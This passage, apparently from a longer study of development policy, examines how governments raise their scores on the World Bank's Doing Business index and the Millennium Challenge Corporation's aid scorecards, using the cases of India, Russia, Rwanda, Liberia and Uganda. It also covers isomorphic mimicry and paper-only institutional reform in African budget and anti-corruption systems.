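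India's construction permits show how a reform on paper could raise a country's score without saving firms time. Kar and colleagues, citing work by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, report that a permit took about 180 days under the rules in 2014, while firms that had obtained one reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from one day to 365. If the government had cut the legal time to 90 days and changed nothing else, Doing Business would have recorded a saving of 90 days and India's score would have risen. A firm that got its permit in 33 days would have saved no time. Neither would a firm that waited 365 days, because officials who already took twice as long as the rules implied would not have obeyed a shorter limit.

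A reform can also take effect without removing the obstacle that matters. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group describes an unnamed country where the government had thoroughly simplified construction permits, but businesses said that at the end of the new process they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

Written rules do sometimes matter. Using 136 surveys, Kar and colleagues found that permits within 15 days were common both in Malaysia, which has a capable state, and in Sudan, which does not. In countries with very weak administrations, these quick permits were more common where rules were stricter, which the researchers interpret as a sign that firms were evading the rules. If that is right, relaxing a rule that officials cannot enforce could lead more firms to comply with it. However, the study compares countries and does not follow any of them through such a reform.

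### Russia's presidential target

In May 2012 the newly re-elected Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 596, which ordered the government to raise Russia's Doing Business rank from 120th in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. The government built performance indicators modelled on Doing Business, and provincial governors later competed with one another on a similar set. Russia also received a reform memorandum and bought advice from the World Bank. In the 2020 edition it ranked 28th, short of the target but 92 places higher than in the 2010 edition.

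Russia's largest rise was in construction permits, from 182nd of 183 countries to 26th of 190. Yet the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reported that some measures of the constraints on firms got worse in business surveys, and concluded that changes in the indicators were little guide to what the reforms had achieved. Bank staff pointed to problems the index did not cover, such as weak competition policy and the difficulty small firms had in joining international supply chains.

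This suggests that the permit reform existed only on paper, but does not prove it. Russia went through sanctions and a recession after 2014, and firms may have been reporting problems unrelated to permits. The president's decree is better evidence of how the ranking distorted priorities, because it gave ministers a deadline for reaching a rank, which they could meet only by working on what the World Bank scored.

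### India's two cities

India criticized the index before its government adopted it. Under Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, India aimed for the top 50. It rose from 133rd in the 2010 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, but when outside economists recalculated its 30-place jump in the 2018 edition with a more consistent method, they found a rise of five places.

Only Delhi and Mumbai counted towards India's rank, so faster permits in another city, such as Chennai, could not raise the country's score. The government still tried to spread reform more widely. From 2014, its Business Reform Action Plan scored the states on indicators inspired by Doing Business and had them compete to make life easier for firms.

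India started with the easier changes, simplifying the procedures for starting a business, paying taxes, trading and getting construction permits. But business groups and foreign investors told the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group that they had not felt the benefits of the country's rise in the ranking. They complained in part that the reforms left out the obstacles that troubled them most, including the markets for land and labour, the bureaucracy and limits on competition. An index of business regulation can hardly cover all of these, so the complaint is stronger evidence that the ranking was a poor guide to priorities than that India gamed it.

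Insolvency, the process for dealing with firms that cannot pay their debts, is a more telling case because the index did score it. India made important reforms to its insolvency law, but business associations said that court cases remained slow and cumbersome. The delays may have been temporary, since a new law needs time and judges who know how to apply it. Still, a score that rose when the law changed could not show whether creditors were getting their money back sooner.

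### Rwanda above the Netherlands

Rwanda organised its reform campaign more tightly than most countries. A Doing Business unit in the Rwanda Development Board, a government agency founded in 2008, drew up an annual reform plan and submitted it to a national steering committee. A parliamentary committee could then speed up the most urgent laws. The government wanted the publicity of being repeatedly named a top reformer, partly to attract foreign investors.

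Rwanda rose from 67th in the 2010 edition to 38th in the 2020 edition, four places above the Netherlands. Whelan and Adhikari had suspected gaming when an earlier edition placed Rwanda above Belgium, and African Business quotes them making the same point about the Netherlands. These comparisons do not prove gaming, since a poor country can have simpler procedures than a rich one and still be a harder place to run a firm because of its roads, power supply or shortage of skilled workers.

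Credit is a better test because the score can be compared with the finance firms had actually obtained. After seven recorded reforms, Rwanda ranked fourth in the world for getting credit. In a 2019 survey that the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group cites, only 12 per cent of Rwandan firms had bank finance for investment and 14 per cent had it for working capital. Firms named access to finance as their main constraint more often than anything else. The indicator scored collateral laws and the availability of credit records, both of which Rwanda may well have improved, but it did not count loans. Lending may also have grown from an even lower level, which a single survey cannot show.

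An earlier Bank evaluation, which the group quotes, found that companies close to the government, the ruling party and the military played "a dominant role in the private sector" and that this limited both competition and the effective implementation of reforms. This is another example of the deals problem, because a law that gives every firm the same rights is worth less to a firm whose competitor belongs to the people who enforce it. Rwanda also missed its goal of becoming a middle-income country by 2020, but it is small and landlocked, which no change to its business regulations could alter.

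### Reforms beyond the indicators

The ranking also led to broader changes with practical effects. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group counted 2,960 national reforms in 184 economies that Doing Business had recorded as improvements since 2010. In a sample of one in five of these reforms, 23 per cent changed laws or regulations, 22 per cent reorganised procedures, 20 per cent introduced electronic systems and 16 per cent cut fees or rates. Firms benefit from online registration or lower fees if officials apply the changes. However, the reforms were drawn from the Bank's own database, so the count does not measure how often officials applied them.

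Some agencies that governments set up to raise their rank later turned to other problems. Morocco's National Business Environment Committee, which began in 2010 with Doing Business as its guide, took on new topics and extended its work to regional governments. Indonesia, whose president wanted to reach 40th place, passed an omnibus law that amended more than 70 laws and went well beyond what the index covered. The evaluators call this a spillover effect. They did not find it in Afghanistan, where reformers kept to the indicators, and they caution that spreading the index's approach was not purely a benefit where the index set the wrong priorities.

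A rising rank did not prove that reforms had succeeded, and governments could also make reforms without improving their indicators or rank. Of 38 Bank country strategies that included work related to Doing Business, 74 per cent achieved or mostly achieved their aims in that area, but only 45 per cent also showed an improvement in the indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Doing Business recorded 27 positive reforms and 8 negative ones in the Democratic Republic of Congo between the 2010 and 2020 editions, and the country's rank went from 182nd to 183rd.

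The best evidence for the index comes from research on the cost of starting a firm. The evaluators searched 9,221 studies on the areas Doing Business covered and kept 103 that met strict standards for establishing cause and effect. These included evidence that lower entry costs encourage people to open firms or register existing ones, and help firms grow. Other studies linked better tax administration to greater compliance, and easier customs procedures to more trade. About 85 per cent of the rigorous studies associated reform with some economic benefit.

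That evidence supports the reforms more than the scores. Many of the studies measured entry costs differently from Doing Business, and the reforms that researchers chose to study may have been more substantial than the typical one. The evaluators also found no rigorous evidence of benefits from what the index measured under construction permits or electricity connections. Russia had made its most dramatic gain in construction permits.

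### Did higher scores raise growth?

Countries with good Doing Business scores tend to be rich, but this does not show that the reforms made them rich, because rich countries may be better at writing and administering rules. Adhikari and Whelan (2023), in *Did raising doing business scores boost GDP?*, tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time. They found that a higher score was followed by at least a temporary fall in gross domestic product (GDP) per head, with little sign of a later gain.

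The 2021 working-paper version explains the method. Whelan and Adhikari first rebuilt the score on a single method for 165 countries from 2006 to 2017, so that changes in the Bank's formula would not look like reforms. They then estimated a vector autoregression, a pair of equations in which GDP and the score each depend on the past values of both. The equation for GDP, with S for the score and t for the year, came out as:

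log GDPₜ = 1.085 log GDPₜ₋₁ − 0.226 log GDPₜ₋₂ − 0.095 log Sₜ₋₁ + 0.069 log Sₜ₋₂ + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all of them alike. Because the variables are logarithms, each coefficient gives roughly the percentage change in one variable that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If the score rises by 3 per cent more than the equations predict, GDP per head is about 0.3 per cent lower the following year (3 × 0.095). As the effect passes through both equations, the estimated loss reaches 0.37 per cent after four years and then fades, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

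The result depends partly on an assumption about timing. Whelan and Adhikari assumed that when GDP and the score moved together within a year, GDP had affected the score. This rules out any effect of a reform on GDP in the year it happens. When they reversed the assumption, GDP rose at first after a reform. The estimates for later years were still negative, but not statistically different from zero. They found no lasting benefit under either assumption, so that finding is more certain than the harm.

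In the richest quarter of countries, a higher score was followed by a clear rise in GDP, while in the other three quarters the estimates were mostly negative. This would fit the idea that better rules help where the state enforces them. But Whelan and Adhikari found no systematic pattern when they divided the countries by governance or corruption scores instead, where a difference due to enforcement should have been easiest to see.

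They offer several explanations for the missing growth. Governments may have met the indicators' criteria only on paper to raise their rank, or the indicators may have measured the business environment badly. The reforms may also have been genuine but caused some disruption at first, and paid off only after the seven years that the estimates cover. The method also does not rule out that governments reform when they see trouble coming, in which case the reform did not cause the slump that followed.

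The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group ran its own regressions on growth, employment, investment, trade and productivity. Many apparent links vanished once it controlled for other factors, and small changes in the model altered the results, so it declined to offer an estimate. National growth figures cannot distinguish a reform that exists only on paper from a real one that had little effect. Surveys of firms before and after a rule change can come much closer to doing so, and in Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's data they showed no sign that cutting the legal time usually shortened firms' actual wait.

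## The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecards for American aid

A high Doing Business rank brought a government publicity and, it hoped, investors, while passing the scorecard of the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, can lead to a large grant. The MCC funds poorer countries through five-year agreements called compacts. Liberia's first compact put $257 million into electricity and roads, according to allAfrica's *Liberia, MCC Shape New Compact Around Power Transmission and Mining Reform*.

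President George W. Bush proposed the agency in 2002 to partner with relatively well-governed countries, which it would identify by objective criteria. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* points out that passing the scorecard does not guarantee a compact, but the vast majority of the countries the agency's board has chosen had passed. In fiscal year 2025, 26 of 76 countries passed, allAfrica reported.

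### The test for fiscal year 2026

The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) divides countries into three groups by national income per head: up to $2,155, from $2,156 to $4,495, and from $4,496 to $7,855. The agency scored 105 countries, including 17 that American law barred from receiving its aid.

Each card has 22 indicators in three categories: ruling justly, economic freedom and investing in people. On 19 of them, a country passes if it does better than the median of its income group, the score that divides the group in half. The other three have fixed limits. Inflation may not exceed 15 per cent, and a country must score above 17 out of 40 for government accountability and above 25 out of 60 for personal freedom. To pass the whole card, it must pass:

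1. at least 11 of the 22 indicators;
2. personal freedom; and
3. either control of corruption or government accountability.

The agency calls the requirements on freedom and on corruption or accountability "hard hurdles", because a country that misses either one fails, however well it scores on the other indicators. Until the 2026 scorecards, countries had to pass on control of corruption and could not substitute accountability. Development experts had objected to letting so much depend on an imprecise measure based on perception surveys.

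The limits of 17 and 25 are older than the data the agency now compares with them. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the formulas that convert the new data to the old scales. With rounded coefficients, they are:

personal freedom = 16.16 × V + 37.24

government accountability = ½ × [(49.78 − 0.525 × T) + (5.483 × B − 11.50)]

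V is the score for voice and accountability in the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a data set from the World Bank and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and a country needs more than −0.76 to pass. T is the risk of bribery, rated from 0 to 100 (the worst) by TRACE, an anti-bribery business association. B is the score from 0 to 10 that experts working for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, give a country for political participation, the rule of law and the stability of the state and its institutions.

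Because the accountability score is an average, a country that received only 4 out of 10 from Bertelsmann would still pass if TRACE rated its bribery risk just below 50. By passing, it would also clear the corruption hurdle, even if it failed the corruption indicator.

### Liberia's card

Liberia competes with 45 other countries in the poorest group. It passed 12 of the 22 indicators on its 2026 card, and its finance ministry published *Congratulations to President Boakai and the Government and People of Liberia* (2025) the same day. An opinion article, allAfrica's *Liberia's MCC Scorecards Tell a Harder Story Than the Politics*, lists the ten failures, which leaves these results:

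| Category | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling justly | Control of corruption, government accountability, personal freedom, freedom of information | Government effectiveness, rule of law |
| Economic freedom | Inflation, regulatory quality, women in the economy, property and land rights, international market access, market competitiveness | Business start-up, trade policy, access to credit, employment opportunity |
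| Investing in people | Health expenditures, chronic disease | Child health, natural resource protection, workforce development, girls' primary completion |

Liberia passed the scorecard because it passed one more indicator than it needed, and its passes included personal freedom and control of corruption. It failed some of the other indicators by a wide margin. allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) gives Liberia 9 per cent for employment opportunity, 20 per cent for natural resource protection and 25 per cent for girls' primary completion. These figures appear to be percentiles within the income group, where a country needs more than 50 to pass.

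A year earlier Liberia had passed 11 of 20 indicators, and the year before that 14 of 20. The rise from 11 to 12 came about because the agency redesigned the scorecard. It dropped fiscal policy and education spending, both of which Liberia had failed in 2025. Among the indicators that remained, Liberia newly passed health spending but newly failed access to credit and employment opportunity. It made up the difference on new measures, such as market competitiveness. The agency had also changed the data behind some of the older indicators, so even the two new failures may not mean that conditions in Liberia got worse. As with Chile and India in Doing Business, a change of method changed the result, but this was not gaming because Liberia's government did not cause the change.

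The 2026 card also relies on old data. Five of its indicators, including control of corruption and personal freedom, come from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, and those scores mostly reflect conditions in 2023. Joseph Boakai became president in January 2024, so the results on corruption and freedom that his government celebrated belonged largely to his predecessor, George Weah. The opinion article treats the card as a record of 2025 and uses it to compare the two presidents, but the data are too old to support that comparison.

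Officials also overstated the result. Patrick Honnah, a government commissioner, said on the radio that Liberia had passed fiscal policy and the rule of law. Local Voices Liberia's fact check *Misleading* found that it had passed neither, and fiscal policy was no longer one of the 22 indicators. allAfrica reported that CENTAL, a Liberian anti-corruption group, warned against relying on "symbolic wins" while impunity remained very high.

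### Evidence that governments respond

The agency has long claimed an "MCC effect", meaning that governments reform in the hope of a compact. Simon Johnson and Tristan Zajonc tested the claim in 2006, when the agency was two years old. They compared countries poor enough to qualify with a control group that could not. After allowing for general trends, they found that potential recipients improved on about 25 per cent more indicators after the agency's creation than before it.

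Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher studied only control of corruption in *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012). They used a triple-difference design, which compares candidates with other countries before and after a change, then adds a further comparison between groups. Scores improved strongly just after the announcement of the agency, but the effect weakened over time. Öhler and colleagues attribute the weakening to governments' growing uncertainty about when the money would arrive and how much they would get.

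A 2013 study by Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice drew on a survey of 640 policymakers and development practitioners in 100 low- and lower-middle-income countries, whose answers supported the view that the eligibility criteria had influenced reform. Officials who have dealt with a donor may give it too much credit for reforms, but they know about decisions inside government that do not appear in any score.

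These studies provide stronger evidence that governments responded than that they governed better. Johnson and Zajonc measured changes in the indicators, so a reform that existed only on paper would count as an improvement if it raised a score. Such reforms are a less likely explanation for the corruption result, because no single law determines that score. But a well-publicised anti-corruption campaign may impress the experts and business people whose opinions the indicator is based on before it reduces bribery.

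### Working on the score

Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which resembles the committees that other governments formed to climb the Doing Business ranking. allAfrica reported that it held a four-day retreat in October 2026 to agree on national priorities and improve coordination between the bodies whose work affects eligibility. Such an office could organise real reforms or look for easy ways to raise the country's scores, and the retreat does not show that Liberia's office is doing either.

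The government is also considering changes to the regulation of electricity and mining. It is unlikely to be doing so to improve its scorecard, because the changes are part of the design of its second compact and none of the 22 indicators measures either sector directly. A study of the options is due in January 2027.

Of Liberia's scorecard results, health spending is the most likely to reflect real improvement. The indicator counts the government's own spending as a share of the economy and leaves out money from foreign donors, so Liberia could not have passed by changing a law. But a country can also pass because its peers cut their spending or its own economy shrinks, and more spending does not necessarily mean better care. Honnah's claims misled listeners but did not change any score, so they were not gaming in the sense used here.

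Other indicators are easier to game. The one on women in the economy measures laws, such as whether a woman may register a business or sign a contract, so a government could raise its score by changing a law without enforcing it. But even a law that most officials and families ignore may matter to a woman who can take her case to court.

For the poorest group of countries, the indicator for girls' primary completion is the number of girls enrolled in the last grade, minus repeaters, divided by the number of girls of the relevant age. A ministry could raise it by promoting pupils automatically, even if they had learned nothing or didn't finish the final year. For the two richer groups, the agency uses censuses and household surveys that record the highest level of schooling people have completed, which a school system cannot change by promoting pupils on paper.

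Missing data can raise a score too. The agency illustrates its measure of natural resource protection with old figures for Cameroon, which scored 40.4 for agriculture, 10.5 for fisheries, 31.5 for ecosystem services and 48.6 for biodiversity, giving a weighted average of 36.7. If the fisheries figure were missing, the agency would take the weighted average of the other three, and Cameroon would score 43.3. The rule is fair to landlocked countries, which have no sea fisheries to protect, but it would also raise a coastal country's score if data were missing for its weakest area.

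In 2008, the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Indicators* page called for indicators linked to policies that a government can influence within two or three years. The 2026 scorecard moved away from this when it replaced vaccination rates with chronic disease, measured by the chance of dying between the ages of 30 and 70 from heart disease, cancer, diabetes or lung disease. That figure is hard to game but also hard to improve. The Center for Global Development notes that a committed government may get further by investing in immunisation than by tackling the many causes of these deaths.

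### Medians and outside producers

Measuring countries against a median makes some kinds of gaming less useful. About half the group fails each of these indicators however much everyone improves, so an easy reform that all governments copy raises the median and helps none of them pass. A government also cannot know in advance exactly what score it will need.

The drawback is that a country's result depends on its peers' scores. In fiscal year 2025, the median for control of corruption in the middle income group was −0.40. A country with −0.45 would have failed, but if its peers' scores had worsened enough to lower the median to −0.50, it would have passed with the same score. Economic growth creates a similar problem, since a country whose income rises above $2,155 per head is then compared with richer countries, which tend to score better.

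Fixed limits give governments a clear target that every country can meet, but they make no allowance for income. The new scorecard applies them to the personal freedom hurdle and to one of the two ways of passing the corruption hurdle. The Center for Global Development found that the pass rate appeared to have risen substantially among countries in the highest income group, and its researcher Charles Kenny has voiced concern about the consequences.

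The agency takes most of its figures from other organisations and publishes its formulas, which protects it from one failure of Doing Business, where World Bank staff could alter a country's figures to please its government. A government that thinks a figure is wrong has to persuade the organisation that produced it, and a correction may come too late for that year's scorecard. The World Bank and Brookings revise past Worldwide Governance Indicators every year, but the board cannot use a revision that appears after it has voted.

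Errors by the agency's data suppliers can also affect its scorecards. The agency used Doing Business data until the World Bank discontinued the index. For 2026 it brought back an indicator for starting a business, based partly on Business Ready, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business. Business Ready also contributes to the indicators for market competitiveness, international market access, employment and land rights. The land rights indicator combines Business Ready's survey of firms on the time and cost of registering property in practice with ratings from a United Nations agricultural fund and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Including the five indicators from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, at least ten of the 22 indicators now depend wholly or partly on data sets that the Bank helps to produce.

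### The agency in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 Congress allowed the Millennium Challenge Corporation to work with some upper-middle-income countries, which now form the highest of its three income groups. The agency says its board chose Fiji in August 2025 to develop a compact and Tonga for a threshold programme, a smaller form of aid for countries that do not yet qualify for a compact. In December the board chose Ecuador, the agency reported to Congress. Fiji and Ecuador both belong to the new income group.

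The board has always been free to consider factors outside the scorecard, and the 2026 rules direct it to consider "America First priorities" in particular, including supply chains and opportunities for American business. Governments cannot earn points for these on the scorecard. If these priorities determine who gets the money, passing the scorecard matters less, and the findings of Öhler and colleagues suggest that governments would then make less effort to pass.

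Countries also have less money to compete for. According to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, Congress gave it $930 million for fiscal year 2025 and $830 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $609 million. Of this, the amount for compacts falls from $650 million to $550 million and then to $329 million.

The selection round for fiscal year 2027 is under way. The agency published its list of candidates on 31 August 2026 (Millennium Challenge Corporation (2026), *Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027*) and has since published a new methodology report. The board selected Liberia in December 2024, after the country passed 11 of 20 indicators, and Liberia is still designing its second compact. According to allAfrica, the board could vote on the compact in September 2027.

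## Uganda and the adoption of institutions that exist mainly on paper

The Millennium Challenge Corporation's main corruption indicator reflects opinion. Global Integrity, an American organisation that assesses safeguards against corruption, instead scored countries separately on their laws and on the enforcement of those laws. Global Integrity (2011) gave Uganda 98 out of 100 ("very strong") for its laws and 51 ("very weak") for putting them into practice. The overall score of 72 ("moderate") did not show this gap.

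### Uganda's laws and their enforcement

The 2011 result was in line with earlier ones. Shortly before Global Integrity's 2009 report came out, staff member Norah Mallaney wrote that Uganda's laws had scored 99.6 in the latest assessment, the highest score the organisation had ever recorded, and that no other country had so large a gap between law and practice. The 2009 report found the widest gaps in Uganda and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Uganda still scored higher overall than Ghana, whose anti-corruption laws were just as good and whose law enforcement was much stronger. Shahryar Malik of Global Integrity explained that Uganda's legal scores were raising its total.

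The questions about law had yes-or-no answers and were fairly easy to pass. Uganda received full marks for the legal protection of anti-corruption groups, although, according to the scorecard's notes, its law allowed the government to supervise groups engaged in advocacy. Many of the questions about practice were scored from 0 to 100, with written criteria for scores of 0, 50 and 100.

The notes also record what happened under these laws. The constitution guaranteed free speech and a free press, but in May 2011 the authorities closed the newspaper Ggwanga. During that year's election, they kept the opposition politician Kizza Besigye off the air in some places. In February 2011 they detained activists for handing out leaflets that called a government payment to members of parliament a bribe. The law required non-governmental organisations to renew their licences and disclose their funding,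 yet many had no licence. Mallaney, citing the journalist Joshua Kyalimpa, adds that officials typically did not collect the asset disclosures of parties and elected politicians, and rarely audited them. The election commission lacked the power to pursue the ruling party.

Later sources describe the same problem. Inspectorate of Government (2014), a report by Uganda's own anti-corruption agency, praised the country's "excellent laws" and said the remaining challenge was enforcing them. According to the UNCAC Coalition, a network that tracks the United Nations convention against corruption, a review by the Anti-Corruption Coalition Uganda (2021), a campaign group, blamed political interference and shortages of staff and money. Uganda also had no law to protect witnesses, so even its written rules were less complete than a score of 98 suggests.

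Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, on which 100 is the best score, gave Uganda 29 in 2012. allAfrica's *Uganda Slips Further in Latest Global Corruption Ranking* (2026) reported that the country scored 25 in the 2025 edition and ranked 148th of 182 countries. A four-point drop on an opinion-based index is weak evidence that corruption has grown, but the scores show no sign of the improvement that two decades of new laws should have brought.

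Malik believes that governments dependent on aid become skilled at designing laws to satisfy donors. He infers this motive from the pattern of scores, and the timing of Uganda's laws supports it better than it supports a wish to impress Global Integrity. Afrobarometer, an African survey network, lists nine Ugandan laws on corruption or related matters, such as public procurement, passed between 2002 and 2013. Five date from 2005 or earlier, before Global Integrity began publishing the gap between law and practice in 2007. Whatever the motive, the laws raised Uganda's overall score well above what its practice merited, as paper reforms did for some countries in Doing Business.

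### Isomorphic mimicry and capability traps

Researchers call this copying of outward form isomorphic mimicry, a term from biology. An edible butterfly that looks like a poisonous one gains protection from birds. Sociologists applied the idea of isomorphism to organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used it to explain why modern organisations look so alike, and argued that competition no longer explained the similarity. As Philipp Krause, a specialist in public budgets, summarises it, organisations copy others because they depend on them, because they are unsure what to do and the others seem successful, or because their profession regards a certain form as normal. They can copy for any of these reasons without evidence that the copied form works better.

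In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied the idea to governments that receive aid. A ministry can win support by delivering services, or by showing that its structure and policies resemble those of successful countries. Donors can check a new law or a training course quickly and report it at the end of the year, while better policing or teaching takes longer and is harder to verify. Officials who adopt the recommended form therefore gain money and approval whether or not the service improves. Their staff learn that following procedure is safer than trying something new.

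The borrowed form also helps to hide failure. If a ministry has the same organisation chart as a successful one abroad, its poor results seem to call for a better policy, more training or more money. Donors may set up a separate unit to ensure that their own project succeeds, which leaves the ministry as weak as before. They may also ask officials to run systems that are too demanding for them, a mistake that Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. Each response sounds reasonable, but together they relieve the pressure on the ministry to show that it can do its job. A country is in a capability trap when it keeps adopting reforms for decades without becoming better able to carry out tasks.

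In the Solomon Islands, for example, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. A 1996 survey in rural areas of several Indian states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. From 2001 a national programme paid for more teachers, training and buildings, and enrolment rose. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. The programme's effect on enrolment was a real gain, but the indicators that improved did not show that teachers were still absent.

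### How long would weak states need?

To show how slowly some administrations improve, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long each would need to reach the level of Singapore. They took three ratings of state capability from 2008 and rescaled each so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10. They then assumed that every country had started from Somalia's level at independence and had improved at a steady pace. With s for a country's score and t for the years since its independence, the time it still needs is:

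years = (10 − s) × t ÷ (s − 1)

Myanmar became independent in 1948 and scored 2.5 for government effectiveness, so it had gained 1.5 points in 60 years. At that pace, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. The published results, based on unrounded scores, vary a good deal between the three ratings:

| Years needed to reach Singapore's level | Government effectiveness | Efficient use of resources | Public services | Average |
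|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 111 | 82 | 400 | 198 |
| Myanmar | 302 | 750 | 500 | 517 |
| Haiti | 640 | 583 | 4,080 | 1,768 |
| Average of the 15 weakest countries | 325 | 488 | 1,204 | 672 |
| Average of the next 15 | 140 | 181 | 305 | 209 |

The assumption about the starting point is generous, because if Myanmar had some administrative capability in 1948, it has gained less since then and would need even longer. Small changes in the score also change the results a lot. With a score of 3 instead of 2.5, Myanmar would need 210 years, and with a score of 2 it would need 480. The date of independence matters just as much. Haiti has been independent since 1804, and working backwards through the formula gives it a government effectiveness score of about 3.2. That is better than Myanmar's, yet Haiti appears to need more than twice as long because the formula spreads its progress over two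 centuries.

Pritchett and colleagues also looked at how ratings in the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service, changed between 1985 and 2009. The median country made no progress on either bureaucratic quality or corruption. Most of the 30 weakest countries got worse, and at that rate would never catch up. Myanmar, however, would reach Singapore's bureaucratic quality in 72 years, far sooner than in the first calculation.

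The figures differ too much to be used as forecasts, but they support the claim that many weak administrations were improving very slowly or not at all. They cannot show that imitation was the reason, since war, poverty or bad government could produce the same numbers.

### Budgets on paper and in practice

Research on public financial management, the work of planning, spending and auditing a government's money, provides evidence closer to the mechanism. *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (Andrews, 2010) compared 31 African governments using Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability assessments. These grade a country from A to D on more than 70 points, and Andrews converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D.

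The governments prepared budgets better than they carried them out. They averaged 2.41 for preparing the budget and 1.71 for external audit. Parliaments averaged 2.37 for reviewing the budget in advance and 1.68 for examining the audit. A general weakness of parliaments cannot explain that difference, because the same parliament does both jobs.

Andrews also separated measures of laws and procedures from measures of practice, and tasks for a few officials from tasks that involve many offices. Governments scored highest, above 2.5 on average, where a few officials had to produce a procedure for preparing the budget. They scored lowest, about 1.9, where many offices had to change how they spent or accounted for money.

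Mozambique had one of the strongest systems in Africa by these standards, with new finance laws and an advanced computer system for payments. Its average grade was B for laws and procedures but C for practice. Officials in the spending ministries told researchers that the system required skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. Senior budget officials from 26 African countries met in Nairobi in 2013 and discussed why many governments had gone from one reform to the next without making their systems more functional, according to Public Finance Focus' *Out of Africa* (2013).

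These scores may have a less troubling explanation. A finance ministry can write a procedure in months, but thousands of officials then have to learn to follow it, so practice would lag behind law even in a successful reform. *Does donor support to public financial management reforms in developing countries work?* (de Renzio, Andrews and Mills, 2011) helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. It found the same pattern in a larger sample, with 93 countries in the main regressions, and tested whether the pattern was related to aid.

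Countries where donors had been involved for longer had better laws and procedures (a coefficient of 0.02), but their practice was hardly any better (0.002, not statistically significant). If practice only needed time to catch up, it should also have been better in those countries. Higher donor spending on these reforms was associated with better scores on both law and practice, but the link was weak. An extra $40 million to $50 million a year went with a rise of only half a point in a country's average score, and donors may have given more to governments that were already doing well.

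De Renzio and colleagues also followed 19 African countries from 2001 to 2010, using a shorter list of indicators. Zambia and Ghana each gained eight points on the summary score, while Uganda lost two. Neither faster growth nor more aid for financial reform consistently explained which countries improved. Because this comparison covers so few countries and uses less reliable data, it mainly shows that the larger study's results may not hold over time.

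### When copying works

In *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), Krause disputes that imitation is a problem in itself, pointing out that governments constantly copy one another and often benefit. Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912) modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, then adapted them to its own needs. In the 1990s Swedish officials reformed their budget process partly because an index of budget institutions put Sweden close to Italy, in what they called the "spaghetti league". Chile and Mexico also borrowed budget methods from richer countries.

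These cases refute the claim that copying prevents a government from building working institutions. They are weaker evidence that copying an institution's form can make it work where little worked before. Chile's budget process already worked well, and Sweden already had a capable administration. Japan is the best example of such a change, but its government chose its own models and had to make them work, whereas a government that copies to satisfy a donor may be paid for the form alone.

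Krause accepts this difference. He describes copying to please donors as "insincere mimicry", and argues that it can be a sensible choice for a government, since adopting a token reform is easier than raising taxes. He is most critical of what he calls institutional ventriloquism, where foreign advisers plan and write the reforms themselves in states too divided to act as one. In a study of eight post-conflict countries, seven tried to introduce multi-year budget plans, and only one succeeded. The attempts took up the time of officials who were still struggling with the annual budget.

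Uganda fits the description of insincere mimicry better than ventriloquism, because its agencies can enforce the law when they choose to. The anti-corruption court convicted seven officials in 2009, four of them for stealing from a global health fund, according to a leaked American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Critics cited by Afrobarometer say the agencies successfully prosecute junior officials and small thefts but "let the big fish swim". Refworld's *Countries at the Crossroads 2012* (2012) attributes this to the government's increasing reliance on corruption to build its political machine. If that is right, a lack of skill explains only part of the gap between law and enforcement, and more training for investigators would not close it. The agencies do lack staff and money, but a government that benefits from weak enforcement has little reason to provide them.

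### A first step or a lasting imitation

A single assessment cannot show whether a new law is the start of real change, because real reform and lasting imitation both begin with good laws and poor practice. Andrews found that the African countries with the best financial systems combined strong laws with signs of improving practice, while a middle group had improved mainly its laws. Countries could therefore be improving their laws first and their practice later. But he compared different countries at one time, and the leading group also had faster growth, more stability and longer periods of reform.

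Repeated measurements of practice in the same country would be better evidence. If a law is a first step towards real change, practice should improve within a few years, even if slowly, and enforcement should begin to reach people with the power to resist it. Officials who respond to the failure of a borrowed rule by changing it to suit local conditions, as Japan did, are probably trying to make it work. Those who pass another law to the same standard model and leave enforcement alone are more likely to be protecting appearances. The government's budget is also evidence, since a ministry that wants an agency to function will pay for its staff after the donors leave.

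By most of these tests, Uganda's anti-corruption system looks like a lasting imitation. Malik dates its main institutions to the early 1990s, and a 2021 review still found them short of money and subject to political interference. *Squared Pegs in Round Holes* (2025), a study of the country's reforms, reports minimal improvement in corruption indicators since the present government took power in 1986. But laws the government ignores can still help people outside it. In August 2010, five judges struck down Uganda's sedition law as unconstitutional, giving journalists some of the protection the constitution had promised them.

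## Elections, courts and women's quotas under authoritarian rule in Rwanda and Egypt

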